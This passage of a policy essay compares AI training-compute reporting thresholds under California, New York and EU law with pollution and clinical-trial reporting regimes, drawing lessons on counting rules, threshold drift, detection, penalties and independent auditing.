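Expert opinion changed quickly. Heim also co-authored *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service that recommended a rule that is "inclusionary by default". Under this rule, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model counts unless a specific exclusion applies. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. If the official rule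 changes as quickly, trends in reported compute will be hard to interpret. A developer that switched from counting only pretraining to counting everything in the example would report 49% more compute for the same model. Like the paper reductions in the Toxics Release Inventory, this increase would exist only on paper.

### How well outsiders can estimate

Outsiders use the same two formulas but have to guess many of the inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the organisation compiles its public figures, starts from the chip type, number format, peak speed and utilisation. If a company does not publish these, Epoch AI may infer them. It might assume, for example, that Google used the generation of its own chips that was current at the time, or that a model from before 2019 used 32-bit numbers. Such inferences become less certain as companies disclose less. Erben and colleagues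 found that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

Prices offer another way in. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a December 2026 discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov explained some of the reasoning. What a company charges for a model's output, together with its profit margin, suggests what the model costs to run, and that suggests how many active parameters it has. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which reproduces the estimate:

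6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's article then supplied a rare check. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Nesov took this to mean that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below 10^26, and suggested 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens for each:

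6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new figure is about a quarter of the old one, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. Such estimates are fragile because the parameter count enters twice, directly and through the number of tokens. Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit rather than an 8-bit format and used its chips less fully than the earlier estimate assumed.

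The pseudonymous user who started the discussion, backslashN, reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, the gap did not arise because Anthropic defined training compute as pretraining alone. backslashN did not mention synthetic data, which accounted for the difference in the invented example.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote that the company had contacted him to say Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are consistent, since $30 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour buys 15 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, that gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

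Both corrections lowered the estimate, but they do not show that outsiders overestimate every company's compute. Both concern the same developer, and a company has more reason to correct a figure that puts it above a legal threshold than one that puts it below. Kaplan's statement is also a developer's account of its own models, the kind of account that outside estimates are supposed to check.

If an outside estimate can be four times too high, it is useful only for detecting very large discrepancies. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations would not be good evidence against a developer that claimed to be below 10^26, but an estimate of 5 × 10^26 would at least justify asking the developer about its count. Public information of this quality could not show that a developer had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and counted only 0.9 × 10^26. Finding that error would require the developer's records or independent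 evidence about its chips.

### Compute errors beside emission-factor errors

The errors in pollution figures provide a sense of scale.

| Source of the difference | Size |
|---|---|
| Approximations the Frontier Model Forum would accept | Less than 5% |
| Margin in the European Commission's guidelines | 30% |
| Counting only pretraining or everything, in the invented example | Factor of 1.5 |
| Assuming that chips run at full speed when utilisation is 40% | Factor of 2.5 |
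| Nesov's original and revised estimates for Claude Opus 4 models | Factor of about 4 |
| Official estimate of methane from American oil and gas, against aerial surveys | Factor of about 3 |
| Estimates by subtraction in Japan's pollution register | Factor of 10 or more |

Outsiders' estimates of training compute seem to be about as unreliable as the official methane estimate was. Developers' own counts should be far better, because a developer has logs of its chips and knows how many tokens it used, while an oil company needs a survey with instruments to find a broken valve. The remaining disagreement is over what to include, which a legislature can settle with a paragraph in the statute.

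A factor of 1.5 still matters when a law applies only above a fixed compute threshold. Suppose ten developers each have one leading model, and the models' pretraining compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27. A counting rule that raises every count by half would move any model between 0.67 × 10^26 and 10^26 across the 10^26 threshold. That interval is 9% of the logarithmic range, so on average about one of the ten developers would be covered under one rule and exempt under the other.

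## What reporting thresholds leave out

A government may have no report about a model because the developer crossed the threshold and failed to file. The developer may also have stayed below the threshold, on purpose or by chance, and owe no report. Or the threshold may no longer cover the models legislators intended, so that one of the most capable models of the year falls below it. The government is equally uninformed in each case, but only the failure to file breaks the law, and heavier penalties would not address the other two.

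The coverage rate hides this difference because it counts only those legally required to report. Suppose four of the ten most capable models of some year took more than 10^26 operations to train, and their developers report all four. A law with a 10^26 threshold then has a coverage rate of 100%, although the government has received reports on only 40% of the models it cares about.

### Industries and sites outside the Toxics Release Inventory

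For its first decade the TRI covered only manufacturers, so copper mines and coal-fired power stations did not have to report, however much they released. EPA added metal mines, coal mines, power stations and several other industries starting with 1998 releases, and these industries accounted for more than half of that year's total. Much of the mining share was metal in waste rock that mines had piled on their own land, so not every pound is equally worrying. Still, the third of manufacturers that failed to file probably left a minor gap by comparison, since they tended to be small.

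The 1986 law also lowered the quantity threshold for manufacturing or processing a chemical in stages, from 75,000 pounds for 1987 to 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. A plant that processed 30,000 pounds a year was therefore exempt for 1987 and 1988 but had to file from 1989. Such plants were added to the register even though neither their pollution nor their compliance with the law had changed.

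### The short form

The 2006 rule change shows how much information can lawfully go unreported. It let more facilities file the short Form A. Since 1995, a facility had been able to use the form for a chemical if it released, recycled, treated or otherwise managed no more than 500 pounds of it as waste. The new rule raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be released. It also allowed the form for most persistent chemicals, such as lead and mercury, if the facility released none.

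GAO calculated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop giving any detailed information, and many others could shorten some of their reports. Two thousand pounds is trivial in a national total, but a report of that amount may contain most of what a town's residents could learn about the plant next door. EPA estimated that industry would save about $6 million a year, or roughly $270 for each of the 22,000 detailed reports at stake. EPA's newer estimates of the paperwork implied savings a quarter lower.

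EPA's working group had dropped the option for ordinary chemicals because of its expected effect on the register. In mid-2006, senior managers restored it at the direction of the White House budget office, although the working group had done no economic analysis of it. Twelve state attorneys general and EPA's Science Advisory Board were among those who objected. When EPA rejected GAO's advice to evaluate the costs and benefits properly, GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule. Congress reversed it in March 2009, after it had applied to two years of releases.

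Even so, EPA learned more from Form A than it would have from no filing. The form names the facility and the chemical and includes a signed statement that the quantities are below the limit. EPA could therefore tell a plant that lawfully gave no figures from one that had failed to file. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations sends the state nothing. Requiring a one-page certificate from any developer within a factor of ten of the threshold would take little effort and would let the state tell most developers that lawfully report nothing from those breaking the law. It would not help with a developer willing to ignore the certificate requirement too.

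### Looking for avoidance

Economists have a standard test for whether companies deliberately stay below a threshold. Suppose an analyst groups plants by how much of a chemical they process, in 1,000-pound ranges. Well away from the 25,000-pound threshold, the number of plants in each group follows a smooth curve, which predicts 100 plants in the group just below the threshold and 100 just above. If the analyst finds 160 below and 40 above, about 60 plants have apparently moved below the threshold, or claim to have.

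The TRI is a poor dataset for this test because plants just below the threshold don't file. The analyst needs figures from elsewhere, such as a state register with lower thresholds. The greenhouse gas programme is slightly better because its data include some sites under the threshold. A site that has been reporting generally cannot stop until its emissions have been below 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three.

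An excess of plants below the threshold also has several possible explanations. Some plants may have switched to a safer chemical, some may have stopped buying at 24,000 pounds to avoid the form, and others may have processed 26,000 pounds and recorded less. Only the last group has broken the law, and the test cannot show how large it is. A plant that uses less solvent just to avoid reporting still has less to spill. But a developer that stays below a compute threshold by training more efficiently may produce a model just as capable as one above it, in which case the public is no safer.

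Ten developers are far too few for this kind of test, but where their models fall relative to the threshold is still suggestive. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026, including some frontier models, took less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "they used considerably less" (quoted by backslashN). A company trying to escape a threshold has most reason to stop just short of it, so models well below it fit better with ordinary efficiency or a wish to save money.

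If Kaplan counted operations the way SB 53 does, the law did not require release reports for most of the 2026 Claude models, and Anthropic could have complied without publishing anything about them.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

A pound of lead is as poisonous now as in 1987, but an operation buys more capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

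capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). To find *k*, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation shares one set of methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year:

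e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take about a sixth as many in a year's time. At that rate it takes

ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months, for the same capability to need only a tenth of the compute. That is the whole distance between the Californian threshold and the European one.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. An estimate based on the models with the most efficient methods at each date has a central figure of 9 and a range from 3 to 40.

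| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute after one year for what now takes 10^26 | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Most of the spread comes from *k*. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain, though the researchers trust that result less.

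Another reason the two-year column is probably too pessimistic is that some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this and assumed the same gain at every scale. If Davidson's pattern holds, drift slows as the necessary training run gets smaller.

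Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one's outputs, has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the estimate. The European Commission's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model, so for a European regulator the threshold may drift by more than sixfold a year.

A steady yearly rate is not a safe assumption either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI had published on 13 of its models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case the company's own code, before any later training. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs or better methods could cause such a drop, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability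 did not speed up to match. But a legislature that had written a sixfold yearly adjustment into law in 2025 would already have reason to check it.

The 10^26 reporting threshold left little margin for improvements in training methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set the threshold at five times that amount. If better methods make training six times as efficient each year, they use up a fivefold margin in eleven months. By the autumn of 2024, a run the size of GPT-4's could therefore have matched what 10^26 operations would have achieved when the order was signed.

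### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, however, a fixed compute threshold also covers more developers, including many who are nowhere near the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November, Sacks added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

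Four days later, Kaplan's article put some frontier models at less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations that Sacks had in mind. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would have missed them, but the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's bill would probably have covered them.

The two kinds of drift require opposite corrections, so a legislature has to decide what its threshold is for. It has to lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to find every model above some fixed level of danger, but raise it if it wants to watch the few leading companies. Belfield assumes that the threshold will rise, so that it only ever affects a small number of systems.

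Lowering the threshold to keep pace with capability would soon bring in the kind of small, uninformed reporters that seem to have caused most non-filing in the TRI's early years. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips that reach 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. After two years at the sixfold rate, a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would reach the same capability for about $4 million. Hundreds of companies could afford that, and some of them would have no lawyer who follows AI legislation.

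Thresholds are also slow to adjust. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If that takes two years, a sixfold annual gain means the threshold will be off by a factor of 36 before it is changed. The European Commission can act faster because it doesn't need a new Act.

### The case for compute, and the alternatives

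Despite the drift, a compute threshold can be applied before a model exists, unlike any of the alternatives. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. By then it may have done harm, or someone may have stolen it. Belfield also considers the burden low and well targeted, because only a few companies can afford a frontier run, they do so once or twice a year, and a company with that much compute can afford to report it.

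Belfield assumed in making this case that compute would keep driving progress, and conceded that the case would be much weaker if there were "significant algorithmic improvements". Kaplan's figures suggest that such improvements have arrived. These improvements weaken the claim that a compute count identifies all the most capable models. Reporting still has the advantage of timing, because it gives advance notice of planned runs above 10^26 operations, even if those are no longer the only runs worth knowing about.

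A revenue test is the easiest to check, since large companies have audited accounts. California already uses one for its heavier duties. On its own, a revenue test would cover high-revenue companies with unremarkable models and miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Companies also earn revenue from a model only after they have built it.

Capability tests measure what legislators worry about and can detect dangers that compute does not indicate. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) caution in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that criteria for registering models may not correspond to risk. They cite a drug-discovery system that no general compute threshold would have covered. It ran on a company's own server and proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to search for them.

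But a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model, and its result depends on who runs it and how. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability score works well for most benchmarks but underrates Claude models on a coding test and overrates them on one that uses images. A legal threshold based on such a score could exempt a model that is exceptional at one dangerous task but mediocre at the rest. The developer also usually runs the tests itself, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to get the model's best performance.

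OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set shared limits partly on pretraining loss. One advantage of using loss as a reporting trigger is that the developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that it therefore leaves out what those stages add. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index against o3's 149. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator could not apply one number to both. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather test finished models, measure how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building their successors, and give outside evaluators access to its internal work. A government would learn far more from this than from an operation count, but it would need skilled staff and a developer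 willing to give them access.

The European Commission and EPA can both impose reporting by designation, which needs no numerical threshold. Designation suits models like the efficient Claude models, whose abilities anyone can test after release. But the regulator must first know that a model exists, so designation gives no warning about models that a company is still training or uses only internally. A designated company can also dispute the decision, and other companies cannot be sure in advance whether they will be designated.

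How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it chooses. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer that falls short on either is exempt. If either were enough, the law would also cover efficient developers that earn a lot, along with some prosperous companies that train only modest models. A narrower change would keep 10^26 operations as the test for frontier developers but require a release report for every leading model they produce, whatever compute it took. The number of reporting companies would stay at perhaps ten, and their reports would again cover most of the models that Kaplan described. The law would still miss a newcomer whose first important model took 5 × 10^25 operations.

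## Inspections, penalties and the decision to file

A company above a reporting threshold can still choose not to file. The usual economic account of that choice is the deterrence model, which assumes that a company obeys a rule only when breaking it would cost more. In its simplest form, a company files if

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

where *C* is the cost of filing, *p* the detection probability, *F* the penalty and *R* the loss of reputation. *R* belongs inside the brackets because a missing report that nobody notices does the company's name no harm.

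The TRI's early years give the model some real numbers. Filing costs a facility about $12,000 a year by EPA's current estimate. EPA's *TRI Compliance and Enforcement* lists a $120,000 settlement with an Illinois forge among its cases from 2024. If every non-filer that EPA caught paid that much, and reputation did not matter, filing would be the cheaper choice whenever the chance of being caught was above 10%. In 1990 it was well below that. Peach told the Senate how far EPA had got with the 10,000 or more facilities that had not filed:

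| Stage reached by March 1990 | Number | Share of 10,000 non-filers | Fine that would outweigh a $12,000 filing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA had identified the facility | 403 | 4.0% | $298,000 |
| EPA had issued a civil complaint | 209 | 2.1% | $574,000 |
| EPA had resolved the complaint | 68 | 0.7% | $1.8 million |

The calculation combines costs from the 2020s with enforcement data from 1990, so its results are only rough estimates. But with any similar figures, almost no factory in the country had a financial reason to file, and about two thirds still did.

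### What the model leaves out

The model could still hold if companies act on the detection probability they imagine, which may be much higher than the real one. To investigate this, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, chose eight serious pollution cases that EPA had publicised in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and states.

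Respondents thought the risk of detection was high, with a median estimate of 70% for a violation like the one in their industry's case. But they knew little about actual enforcement. Only 42% recognised the case when the interviewer described it, and 68% of those willing to guess the fine gave a figure about ten times too low.

About 63% of respondents said that hearing of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their firm to act, most often by reviewing its environmental programme. Larger firms were more likely to have acted, and so were respondents who could describe particular cases. Respondents who expected a larger fine, or thought a fine more likely, were no more likely to have acted, although they should have been if fear of punishment drove compliance.

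Thornton and colleagues suggest that most firms already intend to comply, and that news of a penalty reminds them to check whether they do and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. They quote Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of people will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will comply as long as the 5% get caught.

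A company can also file out of duty or habit, without any calculation. In another survey that Thornton and colleagues cite, home builders ranked a duty to follow building rules well above fear of fines. A company that has put someone in charge of the July form may keep filing every year out of habit until that person leaves.

The survey is limited as evidence about reporting laws because firms described their own behaviour and the cases involved gross pollution, such as a Denver metal plater that kept discharging into the sewers after 56 warnings. No question covered the chance that the authorities would notice a missing form, which for the early TRI was far below 70%.

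Ignorance has the opposite effect to duty, since a higher fine changes nothing for an owner who has never heard of the register.

*C* is also harder to measure than it appears in the model. Paperwork is often the smaller part of it. A report can embarrass the company, move its share price or trigger further duties, as a compute notification does in Europe. An analyst can include these effects in *C* without changing the formula, but a regulator cannot look up the total. A fine large enough to outweigh the paperwork may be far too small once the other effects are counted.

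### How EPA looked for missing filers

The 1986 law gave EPA no explicit authority to inspect facilities for TRI reporting, so its inspectors relied on powers they had under other environmental laws. In 1991 GAO asked Congress to grant that authority, but later closed the recommendation because nobody had introduced a bill.

GAO also found that several EPA regions were not screening properly for non-filers. EPA responded with national guidance on which facilities to target, trained its inspectors in fiscal year 1994, and planned to concentrate on four regions that already used its targeting system. GAO recorded these steps as progress but did not report how many non-filers EPA found as a result, so their effect is unknown.

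Much of the early outreach addressed residents rather than factories. Peach reported a telephone poll in three high-emission counties, where 54% to 60% of residents did not know that the data were public. Informing residents might help indirectly, since a neighbour who looks up the local plant can notice that it is missing from the data, but it would not tell the owner of a small workshop that a form was due.

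EPA also compares the TRI with its other databases, such as those on air pollution and chemical production, and sends its regional offices lists of facilities that appear in those databases but not in the TRI. This is much cheaper than visiting factories at random, but it is then difficult to determine which of the listed facilities were actually required to report.

### The 2017 matching exercise

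The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) mainly used TRI data to look for facilities missing from other programmes. Its title could be misread as a finding that compliance with the TRI itself is high.

One of these was the Risk Management Program. A facility that holds more than a threshold quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances in a single process must file a plan for accidental releases. TRI reports include the largest amount of each chemical on site during the year, so a facility that reported a large stock but had filed no plan looked suspicious. The auditors found hundreds of such facilities in the 2014 data. EPA was running its own search at the same time, and its results resembled those of two earlier attempts:

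| Search for missing risk management plans | Possible non-filers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, four states, 2009 | 39 | 0 |
| EPA's Dallas region, following up the 2009 report | About 250 | 1 |
| EPA, nationwide, 2016–17 | 563 | 4 |

The last row was provisional because five regions were still checking some of their candidates and a sixth had no results. But the four regions that had finished had investigated 118 facilities and found no real non-filers, so the final rate was probably low as well.

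Most of the candidates were false alarms because the two programmes count differently. The TRI counts the total amount of a chemical at a site, while a risk management plan is required only if a single process holds enough of it. Nitric acid below 80% concentration can appear in a TRI report but does not require a plan. Some plants had reported acids that form in their smokestacks as if stored in tanks. EPA staff often had to write to a facility, and sometimes visit it, to find this out. The EPA's Dallas region ruled out 172 candidates from its own records and sent letters to the other 78, telling them to explain themselves or pay a penalty. All but one of the 78 had a good explanation.

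The auditors tried the same approach with permits for discharging waste into rivers and lakes. They found permits for some of the largest dischargers on the list but could not determine whether the rest had them, because the data lacked specific addresses.

EPA also ran the comparison in reverse, looking for facilities that had filed a risk management plan but no TRI report between 2011 and 2015. About 4% of them had been required to file one. EPA staff said that other sources, such as its air emissions inventory, were more useful for finding TRI non-filers.

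These percentages cover only facilities that had already filed something with EPA, so they cannot replace the 1991 estimate that a third of facilities had not filed. They are good evidence that companies that have filed under one programme usually comply with a related one.

The most useful result was a change to the TRI's filing software, which since the 2016 reporting year has alerted a facility when its stock of a chemical suggests that it may need a risk management plan. Most facilities that responded said they had already filed one. A prompt like this costs little and needs no inspector. It would also suit AI laws. The European notification form could remind a developer that it may have to register in New York, and the Commission would not have to share anything confidential.

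### Discounts for companies that report themselves

A company that discovers it should have been filing for years has a new decision to make. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay *p* × *F* on average. If it comes forward and the regulator reduces the penalty by a fraction *r*, it pays (1 − *r*) × *F* for certain. Leaving reputation aside, it gains by coming forward only if

1 − *r* < *p*

At the 4% detection rate of 1990, the discount would have to exceed 96%. Halving the fine would not persuade anyone who made this calculation, which may be why many American states offer complete immunity.

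*Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) describes federal and state incentives for environmental self-audits. EPA's Audit Policy offers incentives to companies that find violations in their own audits, report them and correct them. Michigan requires a facility to announce an audit beforehand if it wants immunity for what the audit finds, so a company can't wait for an inspector to visit and then claim that it was already auditing itself.

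Studies disagree on whether such audits improve compliance. One found better compliance with air pollution law at plants whose parent companies had audit programmes. Another found no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste law in Michigan. Evans and colleagues then showed that the estimated effect depends on whether the analyst accounts for decisions made at headquarters rather than at the plant. None of this research counted TRI reports, so it is still unknown how many missing reports self-disclosure has brought in.

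### Clinical trials and the fines that nobody imposed

Finding the non-filers is not enough if nothing happens to them afterwards. The detection model hides this by rolling two chances into one, so it helps to write the chance of paying a fine as

chance of detection × chance of a fine after detection

In American clinical trials, a missed report is likely to be detected but almost never penalised. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of most trials regulated in the United States to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors must also post the results there within 12 months of a trial's primary completion, whether or not they are favourable, as the University of Oxford explains in its summary of a study in *The Lancet*. Because the trial is already on the register, anyone can see when its results are overdue, whereas EPA never had a list of the factories that owed it a report.

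The penalties also look severe. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) gives a maximum fine of $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that ignored the law for a year after the fines began could owe $3.65 million for one trial.

Compliance has still been poor. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules. The share of trials that have posted no results at all is lower. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, estimated in a press release that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the site (FDA, 2026). The share is 21.5% in an independent tracker, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results. TranspariMED attributes part of the difference to the law's drafting,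 because officials have to search each trial's files to learn whether the law covers it.

Officials have hardly used their powers. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which lists every formal notice of noncompliance and any resulting fine, showed eight notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more in October. In March 2026, the FDA had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be overdue or incomplete. The ten notices, issued over more than five years, equal about 0.3% of that number.

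A sponsor that receives a notice has 30 days to comply before it risks a fine. It can therefore miss the deadline by years and post the results only if a notice arrives, which it probably never will. The daily fine applies only to sponsors that ignore the notice, so raising it to $100,000 a day would barely affect the decision to file on time.

The FDA's few notices seem to have worked. By July 2023 the agency had issued five, and four of the sponsors had dealt with the problem, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. TranspariMED expects the mass reminder to bring in hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped petition the FDA for fines, worried that the reminder might be "more symbolic than substantive".

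The Oxford study found that companies complied far more often than universities, hospitals and governments, and that results from trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time. The Scientist's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* described an official audit of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. About half of the NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020 did not have them reported on time, and the NIH let some of those responsible start new trials.

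Fines cannot explain why companies did better, because nobody paid any. Companies probably have more staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, and more to lose if they displease a regulator that must approve their products. That is mildly encouraging for compute reporting, where all the likely reporters are large organisations and most are companies. But the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and mentioned the effect on share prices. Even a company with a good compliance department may withhold a report that would hurt it.

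### Fines under the AI laws

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers. This is very little for the largest developers. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The European maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage is the higher of the two, and 3% of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, it would come to about $2 billion:

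4 × $17 billion × 0.03 = $2.04 billion

An actual fine could be much smaller, because the Act bases the maximum on turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that pace would put the maximum at $168 million, still 168 times New York's maximum.

The deterrence model shows how likely each fine would have to be before it outweighed the cost of complying. The costs in the first column are invented, and the table leaves out reputation:

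| Cost of complying | Chance needed if the fine is $1 million | Chance needed if the fine is $2.04 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (staff time for a simple filing) | 10% | 0.005% |
| $10 million (a large safety programme) | No chance is high enough | 0.5% |
| $500 million (a delayed release) | No chance is high enough | 25% |

New York's fine could be enough to deter a developer from skipping a form, but not enough on its own to make it delay a profitable model.

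A larger maximum fine can be the weaker deterrent if offenders are less likely to be fined. If New York fined nine out of ten offenders the full $1 million, offenders would pay $900,000 on average. If the Commission fined one offender in 10,000 the full $2.04 billion, the average would be $204,000.

Nobody knows yet how likely a penalty is, because the Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months and New York's law is not yet in force. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail. That is sensible when companies are struggling with unclear rules, but it carries the same risk as the FDA's 30-day window, because a developer that expects talks before any fine loses little by waiting until the regulator asks.

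In serious cases, the AI Office can go further than a fine and ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It seems unlikely to do this over a late form, but a developer that had hidden a model altogether could not rule it out.

Reputation may also matter more among ten developers than among thousands of factories. Journalists, customers and employees follow these companies closely, and each developer watches the others. If Bowles was right about the 75%, this attention could also weaken compliance, because the other nine would quickly learn if one developer had ignored the law and gone unpunished.

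The chance of detection also differs between duties under the same law. Anyone can see that a safety framework is missing from a developer's website, but outsiders can't see that a developer has undercounted its operations and concluded that it is exempt. Guha and colleagues point out that finding misstatements and omissions takes auditors or whistleblowers inside the company. If New York detected every missing framework but only one false count in a hundred, and imposed the $1 million maximum each time, the expected fine would be $1 million for the first offence and $10,000 for the second, which is less than a factory spends each year on its TRI forms.

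## Checking reported figures against independent evidence

A fine for reporting a false figure deters nobody if the authority cannot show that the figure is false. Pollution regulators have looked for proof in auditors' measurements, smokestack instruments, automatic air monitors and satellite readings. Most of these have counterparts for training compute, although several are still only proposals.

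### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Under the original 1996 system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements.

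Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of these at random to a system with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
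- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat $900 or so, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

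The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. An auditor can write down a figure slightly below the limit without measuring anything, and such a figure keeps the plant out of trouble.

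Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of dust readings under the new system were still just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

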